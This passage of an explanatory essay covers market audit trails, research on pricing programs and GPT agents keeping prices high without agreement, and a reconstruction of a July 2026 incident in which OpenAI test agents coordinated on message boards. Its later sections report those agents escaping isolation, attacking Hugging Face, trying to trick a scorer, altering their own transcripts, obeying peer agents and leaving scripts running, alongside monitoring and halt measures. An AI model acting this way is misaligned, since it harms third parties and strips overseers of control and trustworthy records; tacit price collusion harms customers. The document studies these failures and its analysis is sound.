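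Deleting old records to save money is harder to defend. RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) reports that an SEC order of March 2026 allows the operators to delete data older than three years. The order also caps spending, and the SEC expects the changes together to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. Sarao was charged almost five years after the crash. His orders were in futures, which the audit trail doesn't cover, but a similar case in shares could now depend on whether somebody became suspicious early enough to save a copy of the data.

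On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613 and take over the audit trail from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that Congress would fund the audit trail and that firms would keep reporting substantially the same data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027. SIFMA, the securities industry's main association, supports the move and had long complained of "insular decision making" and cost overruns (*It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*).

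A single owner would at least make it clear who is responsible for gaps in the record. But the record would then depend on annual funding from Congress, which may be tempted to cut spending between crashes because they are rare. The proposal would also leave futures in separate records under a different regulator. To find out whether a fall had begun in futures or in shares, investigators would still have to combine two sets of data and rely on their timestamps being consistent.

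## Pricing algorithms: high prices without an agreement

If two sellers' pricing programs keep prices a fifth too high for years, the harm may be harder to notice than a stock market crash, because customers never see the lower prices they would otherwise have paid. Experiments show that programs can keep prices too high without exchanging messages or being told to. It is also hard to prosecute sellers for such prices, since competition law usually requires an agreement.

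Economists distinguish collusion from prices that are merely high. A seller may charge too much because its pricing program is badly designed, in which case a better-designed rival could take its customers. In *tacit collusion*, each seller keeps its price high because a cut would provoke a costly response from the others. To tell the two apart, one has to know what would happen if a seller cut its price, even when none has done so.

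### Two programs in a simulated market

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated market in which two pricing programs compete. The programs sell similar but not identical products that cost 1 to make, and a program that lowers its price wins some of its rival's customers. If both maximised only the current period's profit, they would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.92. In each period, both programs choose at the same time from 15 prices, ranging from just below 1.47 to just above 1.92.

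The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with a score for every price it could charge in every situation. A situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 225 situations and 3,375 scores. After each period, the program updates the score of the price it has just charged:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the new situation)

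The learning rate α sets how much the latest result counts, and δ sets how much future profits count. The program has no instructions to retaliate or cooperate. In each period, it either charges the price with the highest score or picks one at random to learn what that price would earn. In the main experiment, it picks at random about two thirds of the time after 100,000 periods and 2% of the time after a million.

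The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and measured the outcome as

profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain is 0% under competition and 100% if the two programs earn as much as a monopolist. It was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of settings, and 85% in the main experiment. In about half of the main sessions, neither program could have earned more by changing its own strategy. In the rest, the programs lost well under 1% of their profit on average by not using the best strategy, so the high prices were not simply the result of badly chosen strategies.

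### Forcing one program to cut its price

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, then took control of one for a single period and made it charge the price that would earn it the most in that period. From the next period on, both programs chose their own prices again.

Suppose both had settled at 1.78, which was a common result. The profits below follow from the market's demand formula, for 100 potential customers.

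| Period | Price of the program forced to cut | Rival's price | Profit of the program forced to cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 32.3 |
| Forced cut | 1.60 | 1.78 | 35.5 |
| Next period | about 1.54 | about 1.54 | about 25 |

The price cut earns an extra 3.2 once, but the rival's response costs about 7 in the next period alone. Prices then climb back gradually, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the response made the cut unprofitable.

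The program that had been forced to cut its price also took part in the price war. When it regained control, its rival's last price was still 1.78, but it kept its own price low because its table already gave low prices the best scores after such a cut. If the forced cut was small, both programs then went even lower, which a system that drifts back to its resting point after a disturbance would not do.

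The researchers also removed the conditions that make retaliation possible. Programs without a memory of past prices cannot punish a price cut, and their profits were only slightly above the competitive level. When δ was 0.35, so that future profits counted for little, the gain fell to 16%. Up to 12 percentage points of that could come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available price.

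### What reading the code would miss

An auditor who read either program's code would find the update rule, which is the same whether the programs end up competing or colluding. The learned table is more informative because it determines what the program will charge in each of the 225 situations. But the tables varied so much between sessions that averaging them showed no clear pattern. An auditor also can't tell from one table whether a price cut would be profitable, because that depends on the rival's table.

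When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% before the programs adapted. The programs' tables had not yet changed, so the high price had depended on which programs were paired.

Forcing one program to cut its price tests the pair directly, so nobody has to interpret the tables. It also supports an explanation that a judge could follow: each program keeps its price high because the other would make a cut unprofitable. The test could have shown this explanation to be wrong, for example if the rival had ignored the cut. However, it requires control of one program and a way to run both together, which researchers have in a simulation but regulators rarely have in a live market.

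### Language models and harmless-looking instructions

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 agents into almost the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them that their competitor was a program.

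The researchers compared two sets of instructions, running each 21 times. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore many pricing strategies. The first also told the agent not to undermine profitability. The second allowed risky or aggressive options and added that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

Prices were above the competitive level with both wordings, but they were much higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to a monopolist's. A change of emphasis was enough to change the price, since the second wording added no information about demand that the agents lacked. When the researchers asked agents with the first wording whether undercutting a competitor sells more, they consistently said yes.

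A third version replaced the second's emphasis on long-run profit with a statement that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. This should make collusion harder, as it did with Q-learning, but prices hardly changed, and price wars were 1.7 times as likely to come up in the agents' notes. In February 2026 the researchers also tested the first wording on a newer model, GPT-5.2. The last column below shows Calvano's measure, calculated from their averages.

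| | Price | Profit per firm | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.47 | 22.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4, second wording | 1.69 | 28.6 | 55% |
| GPT-4, third wording | 1.69 | 28.3 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, first wording | 1.79 | 27.2 | 43% |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 33.8 | 100% |

GPT-5.2 charged more than GPT-4 did with the second wording but earned less. This can happen when the two firms' prices differ or exceed the monopoly level.

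Most sentences about price wars in the agents' notes were about avoiding them, which suggested a motive for keeping prices high. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to earlier points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence such as "avoid drastic price drops". Prices rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered them by 0.038. This experiment is much better evidence than the notes alone, which might not have reflected what drove the agents' choices. But the average prices in the table are at least 0.2 above the competitive level, so avoiding price wars, as measured here, explains only part of the difference.

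The evidence of retaliation is also weaker than for Q-learning. When a rival had charged 0.10 less in the previous period, an agent's price was on average only 0.01 lower with the first wording and 0.002 lower with the second. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with rewards and punishments, but the evidence comes from prices the agents chose themselves. Forcing one agent to cut its price would show more clearly whether undercutting is profitable.

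A seller who wants to avoid collusion might ask the model whether using it would lead to collusion. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 this question, the answer was no.

### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations have to publish their prices and pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues had no list of the stations that used the software, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) they looked for sudden shifts in behaviour that it would cause, such as more price changes per day and faster responses to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures shifted within four weeks, and about 20% of stations met this test.

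Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. The researchers therefore used adoption by the rest of a station's brand to predict whether the station itself would adopt. In an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report that adoption raised margins by about 15%. A margin is the difference between price and cost, so the pump price rose by a much smaller percentage.

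Stations without local competitors did not increase their margins when they adopted pricing software. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, their margins should have risen too. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40%, but only if all of the stations adopted the software. Stations in these areas also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase.

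One would expect these results if the programs had learned to make price cuts unprofitable. The results do not prove this, because nobody could make a station cut its price to see whether the cut was profitable. The researchers also did not know which software each station used. If neighbouring stations used the same product, its supplier may have linked their pricing, which would be a different explanation with different legal consequences. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any of the companies behaved anticompetitively.

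### Slow learning, identical firms and simple markets

The most common objection to the Q-learning experiments is that the programs learn too slowly to matter. At one typical setting they needed 850,000 periods to settle, which would take about eight years if prices changed every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms could train their programs in simulations first. When trained programs were matched with new partners, they settled in less than a tenth of the original time. The results with language-model agents are stronger evidence against the objection, since those agents needed no training in the market and reached high prices within 300 periods.

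Another objection is that the two firms were identical, which makes it easier to settle on a common price. When Calvano and colleagues cut one firm's costs to a quarter of the other's, the profit gain fell only from 85% to 71%. Fish and colleagues also found high prices when one firm sold a better product, and when one agent had the first wording and the other the second. In that last case the agent with the second, more competitive wording earned more, so a firm may do better using it if its rival keeps the first. Real competitors may use quite different programs, though, and these results provide little evidence about that case.

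A stronger objection is that the simulated markets were simple. The gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. It fell below 60% when a firm entered and left at random, and price cuts were then often profitable. Calvano and colleagues also did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs. Such changes would make it hard for a rival to tell whether the firm was trying to undercut it or responding to cheaper supplies. The German study partly answers this objection because it concerns a real market, but petrol is unusually easy to collude on because it is nearly the same everywhere and every station can see its competitors' prices.

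### Why the law looks for an agreement

US federal law prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and EU law prohibits agreements and concerted practices between firms. Neither law prohibits a firm from watching its competitor's public prices and deciding for itself not to undercut them. According to Clark and Ershov, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would therefore not break competition law in most countries, even if the result is the same as a cartel's.

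There are good reasons for this rule. Prices can be high because of high costs rather than collusion, and courts cannot easily tell which. When people set prices, it is also hard to know how a firm would have responded if its rival had cut its price, so courts look for emails and meetings instead. Pricing programs leave no such evidence, but unlike people, they can be rerun to see how they would have responded. Agents that can send messages may still leave such evidence. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by Andon Labs in which language models used other means of communication to collude.

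A firm is still responsible for an agreement that it carries out through software. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His remark doesn't settle whether a firm is responsible if it never agreed to anything.

### RealPage and the shared provider

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters sued the company and about 50 large apartment owners and operators, claiming that the software helped landlords collude. Unlike Calvano's programs, these landlords shared a provider that the law could target. If competing landlords give their confidential data to one provider and follow its recommendations, lawyers can argue that the provider is the hub of a conspiracy and the landlords are its spokes.

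Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court has approved the settlements, according to a filing of 15 October. Because these defendants settled, no jury decided whether they had conspired.

The US Justice Department also sued RealPage and settled. Under the terms it announced in November 2025, the software may not use competing landlords' current confidential data to set rents, and RealPage may train its models on such data only if it is at least twelve months old. A court-appointed monitor checks compliance.

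Several states are still suing, and they reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement leaves them nothing to sue over (Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). One landlord, LivCor, has agreed to pay nine states $7 million (Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*). The judge in the District of Columbia's case has cancelled the March 2027 trial date (Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

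Companies are not always liable just because they use the same provider. In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The plaintiffs had not claimed that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, has made such cases easier to bring because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. The law covers pricing algorithms that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. It prohibits firms from using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or from pressuring another firm to adopt the prices it recommends. New York has gone further for rented homes by banning landlords from setting rents with software that combines and analyses several landlords' data.

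In June 2026, drivers brought one of the first cases under AB 325, against companies that together operate more than 1,700 petrol stations in California and use software from Kalibrate. PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) reports their claim that the software raised petrol prices by up to 22 cents a gallon. According to ABC News' *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (2026), they also say that it discouraged stations from undercutting one another and had a "restoration" tool to help nearly all stations in an area raise prices together. No court has yet examined these claims. If they are true, the case is much more like RealPage than like two programs that learned separately.

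### Testing, limits on data, and liability for outcomes

Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing programs in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues propose that authorities and courts demand the programs once they suspect collusion, and test them in a model of the industry. The second proposal seems more workable, because a Q-learning program has no strategy to test until it has learned one, and a language model's behaviour can change when someone edits a sentence in its instructions. As with the conventions in the naming game, a program tested alone may also behave differently from one that faces its real competitors.

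A test also needs a standard for what counts as punishment, because matching a competitor's price cut is normal competition and benefits customers. The test should check whether prices return to a high level afterwards and whether the firm that cut its price ends up worse off. A tester would have to follow both programs for many periods and compare their profits with those from a run without the price cut. Tests of prices alone could miss other forms of collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms divided markets between themselves without communicating directly.

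Limits on data are easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a provider uses one landlord's confidential records to advise another. They are a good remedy for cases like RealPage, but they would not affect Calvano's programs, which used only published prices and their own profits. Publishing prices less often would slow retaliation, but it would also make cheap petrol harder for drivers to find.

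Authorities could instead restrict the algorithms. Some economists propose banning pricing rules that make collusion more likely, and Clark and Ershov say such rules are in the code, where authorities can find them. This is true of rules that a programmer wrote, but not of a learned table or a language model. A ban on remembering competitors' past prices would have worked in Calvano's simulation, but in a real market it would also stop a shop from responding when a competitor cuts its prices.

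Liability for outcomes would avoid these difficulties, because firms would answer for high prices however they arose. But someone would have to establish what the competitive price would have been. In the simulation it was known to be 1.47, while the German researchers needed detailed price data and a statistical method even to estimate the effect on margins. Such liability could also punish a shopkeeper who gave a program ordinary instructions and had no control over the competitor's program. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of harm grew, firms that had broken competition law might have to prove that their algorithms did not contribute. It also suggested extending liability to those who supply the technical expertise. Both ideas would help most where there is already a violation or a supplier to pursue.

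It would be fairer to hold firms liable for failing to check their pricing programs, as with conventions that a company could have predicted by simulation. A large seller could reasonably be required to keep its program's instructions, versions and price history, test how the program responds to rivals' price cuts, and change it if tests show that it punishes them. Enforcing this duty wouldn't require proof of an agreement or of the exact competitive price.

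Since November 2023, Germany's Federal Cartel Office has been able to impose remedies even if no firm has broken the law, provided that it has investigated the sector and found a significant and continuing disruption of competition. This power suits tacit collusion better than prosecution does, because the problem lies in how the firms' programs interact. The remedies can change how the market works in future, but they do not by themselves compensate customers who have already paid too much.

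## The OpenAI agent swarm of July 2026: reconstructing a collective from its records

In July 2026, a population of AI agents left more than 70,000 messages and files for investigators to read, whereas pricing programs can keep prices high without exchanging messages. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could break into software, and it intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to work together or to attack Hugging Face. The agents got past the barriers that were supposed to isolate them and altered some of the records of their own actions.

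Two accounts appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), and three outside researchers published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

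| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board |
| 4–8 July | Agents overload a shared internal service; OpenAI rebuilds it, which wipes their messages, and restarts its tests |
| 8 July | Agents start new message boards |
| 11 July | Most of the agents on the main board join the attack on Hugging Face |
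| 12 July | Many agents stop running at the same time |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were involved |

### Impossible tasks and a mistaken belief

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent has to use a specific weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Its developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI found that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. If agents had been equally likely to discuss any task, the figure would have been about 22%.

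Agents with different tasks had little use for one another's solutions, but a way to trick the automatic scorer would have helped all of them, so the impossible tasks gave them a common aim. They had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version had no such check, so many agents spent days trying to get around it when they already had an answer that would have passed. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about the scorer.

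Someone who knew only the real scoring rule would have expected these agents to submit their answers and stop. Explaining why they carried on requires evidence of what they believed, which comes from their *chain of thought*, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. This text calls for the same caution as any model's account of itself.

Wijk and colleagues had a language model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. The researchers did not have time to check the results in detail.

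| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain access or resources that agents could share | 66 |
| To see what they might find | 44 |
| Because another agent assigned them the work | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents refused to take part, but among those that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

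### How the agents organised themselves

The message board worked by stigmergy, like the termites' pellets. An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, started the main board on the evening of 8 July with a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The founder misunderstood what it had started. When other agents replied, it wrote that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, but most were responding to its example. It also didn't know that other agents had been using a different board for about five hours. As in the naming game, an agent inside the group was a poor source on how the group had formed.

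About ten hours later, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, which let it run for longer. The founder shared its notes with the newcomer, which became the most active coordinator in the days before the attack. It sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to it.

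This coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators took over much of the work. Wijk and colleagues consider these figures uncertain because they combined two ways of counting assignments.

Some projects needed an agent to run an experiment that would probably ruin that agent's own task but could give the others useful information. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents near the end of their budgets and pressed them to volunteer. Several agreed, often reasoning that they had little left to lose. An overseer who assumed that each agent cared only about its own score would not have predicted this.

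The agents also developed rules for working together. They used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a proposal, and an "owner" was in charge of a shared file or project. These rules often worked. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and invited the others to consent or object. Another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped it. When the owner of a shared file stopped responding, another agent looked at how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and took over after nobody objected.

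Nobody could enforce the rules, though. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead with a risky plan, and others ignored requests to pause. The rules could also lead an agent to set aside its doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this message as authorisation, although the other had no authority to give it.

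On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began using digital signatures to prove who had written a message. By the end of that day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Mailboxes invented twice

At first, most messages went into one long list. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a separate mailbox for replies and announced it on the board, but nobody ever used it.

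About five hours later, another agent had trouble with the length of the list and came up with the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first attempt. It announced its own mailbox, and a few minutes later tried to reply to a second agent through that agent's mailbox. The second agent didn't have one yet, so the reply had to go on the main list. Five hours after that, the second agent posted in the inventor's mailbox, and later created its own.

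The idea then spread by imitation. In the earliest clear case the researchers found, an agent looked at another's new mailbox and copied it within about seven minutes, reasoning that it would have fewer messages to read. Its mailbox eventually received 124 entries. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages using mailboxes.

A mailbox is useful only if other agents post in it, so using mailboxes was a convention in the same sense as the letters in the naming game, although agents also had a practical reason to prefer mailboxes to the old list. The two inventions show why investigators need to trace who read a message as well as who wrote it. No one had followed the example of the earliest mailbox on record, but an investigator who looked only at who wrote first could mistake it for the origin of the convention.

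### Was the collective leaderless?

The records contain no agent that was in charge of the group. OpenAI had not appointed a coordinator, and even the most active agent sent only a small share of the assignments. Some outsiders initially assumed that there had been a leader. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes a question about whether the "top-level agent" knew about the hacking.

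But the group was not decentralised in the strict sense either, because some agents directed others and all of them could read the same board. It had leaders but no central controller. The leaders' authority depended on other agents choosing to follow them, and their role, like the mailboxes, emerged without anyone planning it.

The board probably mattered more than the leaders. The main coordinator before the attack did not start the attack. Hundreds of agents joined after reading about other agents' discoveries, and only 25 of the 100 agents in the table cited an assignment. About 80% of the messages that the researchers could classify shared or requested information, while about 5% coordinated work.

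A better test would be to remove the leaders and see what happened. Something close to this happened early on 12 July, when many agents suddenly stopped, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity on the board then fell sharply, but so many ordinary members stopped at the same time that it is impossible to say how much the loss of the leaders mattered. By the next day, another agent was coordinating some of the remaining work.

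OpenAI had already removed the board once, when it rebuilt the shared service in early July and wiped the agents' messages, but agents created two new boards within about a day of the tests restarting. Similarly, wiping the pheromone off the ants' bridge would not stop the ants from laying a new trail. The agents still had impossible tasks, a place where they could leave messages, and a tendency to cooperate. To make a lasting change, an overseer would have had to alter at least one of these.

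### Three researchers and 1,300 transcripts

The outside inquiry also tested whether a small team could work out how a large group of agents had behaved when nobody had watched the group as a whole. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August, under the following terms.

| | Terms |
|---|---|
| Payment | None, but OpenAI provided free use of its model worth about $400,000 |
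| Records | The contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' reasoning |
| Staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| OpenAI's systems | No direct access, but the team could ask for more data |
| The main model in the attack | No access; OpenAI had deactivated it |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information, except the general scope and terms of the inquiry |
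| Excerpts | At most thirty word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning |

The researchers could also state whether they thought OpenAI had removed anything important, and they reported that it had not, except where the text said so. This is a useful safeguard because a company may remove material to protect legitimate secrets, and readers cannot assess what was removed. But the researchers also acknowledge a conflict, because they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this affected some of their decisions about the report.

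The agreement covered the period from 26 June to 13 July and seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. It excluded the message boards in May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, so the inquiry could not explain why OpenAI had failed to stop the agents.

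### Checking whether the records were complete

For their first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Selecting transcripts this way can make a group look more uniform than it was, because it favours agents that took part in the attack.

To find out how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to its author. Fifteen were about the attack, and they could trace only three of these to a transcript. OpenAI later searched more closely and traced six. The first search had overlooked some transcripts, but most of the relevant ones were clearly missing. When OpenAI repeated the check with roughly 300 messages about the attack, it could trace only a quarter of them.

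OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. This time the selection included agents from the test whose transcripts mentioned the main board. The researchers drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six to a likely author. They found no author for the remaining message.

They concluded that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample reasonably supports a figure above 95%. If 5% of the messages had come from missing agents, a sample of 100 would contain at most one such message only about 4% of the time. The transcripts covered only a little over 90% of the activity, because many had gaps or ended early.

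This check does not cover messages that agents sent elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the messages agents exchanged through the shared service, but the researchers did not examine this estimate carefully. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained access that could have let them delete or change messages. The researchers think this probably did not affect the record much, but they could not rule it out.

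The additional transcripts changed the researchers' explanation. They had thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage in a large project, and learned only on the third visit that it was part of an agent's name. On that visit they also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries. All the alterations they found were small tests, but more skilful ones would be harder to detect.

It was also hard to tell which agents had copied which, because the transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The researchers looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time and used these to estimate when its other actions took place. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them from the remaining ones. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was wrong by about nine hours,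 and errors were probably more common where agents had rarely seen the time.

### AI agents as investigators

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person more than thirty years of full-time work. The researchers therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. These agents searched the full collection for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people or help other agents, and the researchers then examined some of the results themselves.

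The analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers took a while to notice some of these errors, and they expect that others remain.

The model also tended to accept the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's files as a harmless test, and the analysis agent's description did not make the deception clear. When the researchers asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

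Another reason for caution was that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, where it made up about 5% of the agents. The researchers saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they could not rule this out. Another company's model would have had its own faults, but it would have provided a check on GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis.

Some results also depended heavily on how the researchers worded a question. One search found that at least 20% of agents had shown a clear interest in altering their transcripts. Earlier estimates used looser criteria and were around 50%, so both figures could be correct.

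The most reliable findings are those that people could check without trusting the model's judgement, such as the number of messages or who wrote a particular one. The findings about motives and deception are weaker. Nobody knew everything that had happened, so there was no agreed answer to check them against, as there is in benchmarks for finding the faulty step in a log. Still, the researchers could not have examined so much material in six days without AI, and they were unusually open about where it had failed.

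### What the inquiry could not establish

The researchers could not determine why so many agents stopped on 12 July. They suspect that something outside the group ended the runs, because the agents had not discussed running out of budget together. They also could not determine how much the collaboration helped overall. An agent working alone could not have done some of the experiments, but the group never found a general way to trick the scorer during the period studied, and some of its projects may have been wasted effort.

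They also could not rerun the events, as researchers could in the naming game, because the main model was unavailable. Nobody could test whether the attack would still happen without the coordinator, or if the agents were told how the scorer really worked. The account is therefore more reliable about the order of events than about which of them were necessary for the attack.

Even so, it appeared less than six weeks after OpenAI's security alert, whereas the main report on the Flash Crash took nearly five months. It helped that the agents' records included their written reasons as well as their actions, that AI did much of the reading, and that a single company held most of the records.

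### How OpenAI explains the incident

OpenAI agrees with the researchers about the impossible tasks, the mistaken belief about the scorer and the importance of the board. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both accounts rely on OpenAI's records and OpenAI used the researchers' findings in its own report.

OpenAI had trained some models to work in teams, and it believes the behaviour arose because this habit spread to situations where agents were supposed to work alone. Unauthorised messages became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Attempts to find hidden files and test the limits of the agents' surroundings also increased, and the training sometimes rewarded them. The theory is plausible, but OpenAI has not reported training a similar model without teamwork to see whether the messages disappear.

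OpenAI also identifies failures of its own. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the board or understand its importance. They treated the outage as a security problem, repaired the service and let the tests continue, without noticing the larger problem.

OpenAI had programs that read agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its ability to recognise this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the result is a poor guide to how well the monitoring would work on a new kind of problem.

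A follow-up experiment provides better evidence about causes. OpenAI tested how likely a model was to break into other systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the same instructions and surrounding software as in ChatGPT. The behaviour therefore depended strongly on the test conditions.

### The central halt and the advantage of a single owner

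OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests models that have access to tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If one of the most serious alerts occurs, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. As with trading pauses, they can intervene before they have a full explanation. The company is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. This training addresses the agents' motive and their willingness to follow one another, both of which remained after the board was wiped.

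In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing frontier training, and included guidelines for investigating incidents. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described moving training and tests offline and using the company's strongest models to look for gaps in the barriers. Those models found ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated, so relying on isolation alone would be unwise.

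On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release, including a central halt for research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a single system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output and can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the output also stops. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

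The 35 seconds are counted from when someone decides to act. In July, about eleven days passed between the first message on the main board and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. A faster halt would have made little difference during that time, because nobody knew there was a reason to use it. How much a faster halt helps depends on the monitoring and on whether staff will stop expensive work because of an uncertain warning.

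OpenAI could build such a halt because it owned the models and controlled the computers that ran them. It could also change the tests, retrain the agents and require every research team to use the same system. A city has similar power over its traffic signals. If the 1,200 agents had belonged to a hundred companies, each company could have stopped its own dozen, but one of them would first have had to notice the group and persuade the others to act.

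Even a single owner has limited control. Some agents had set up scripts that sent messages after the agents had finished, so stopping a model's output does not necessarily stop everything it has started. Agents had also gained a foothold on another company's systems, which OpenAI could not simply switch off. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's security alert.

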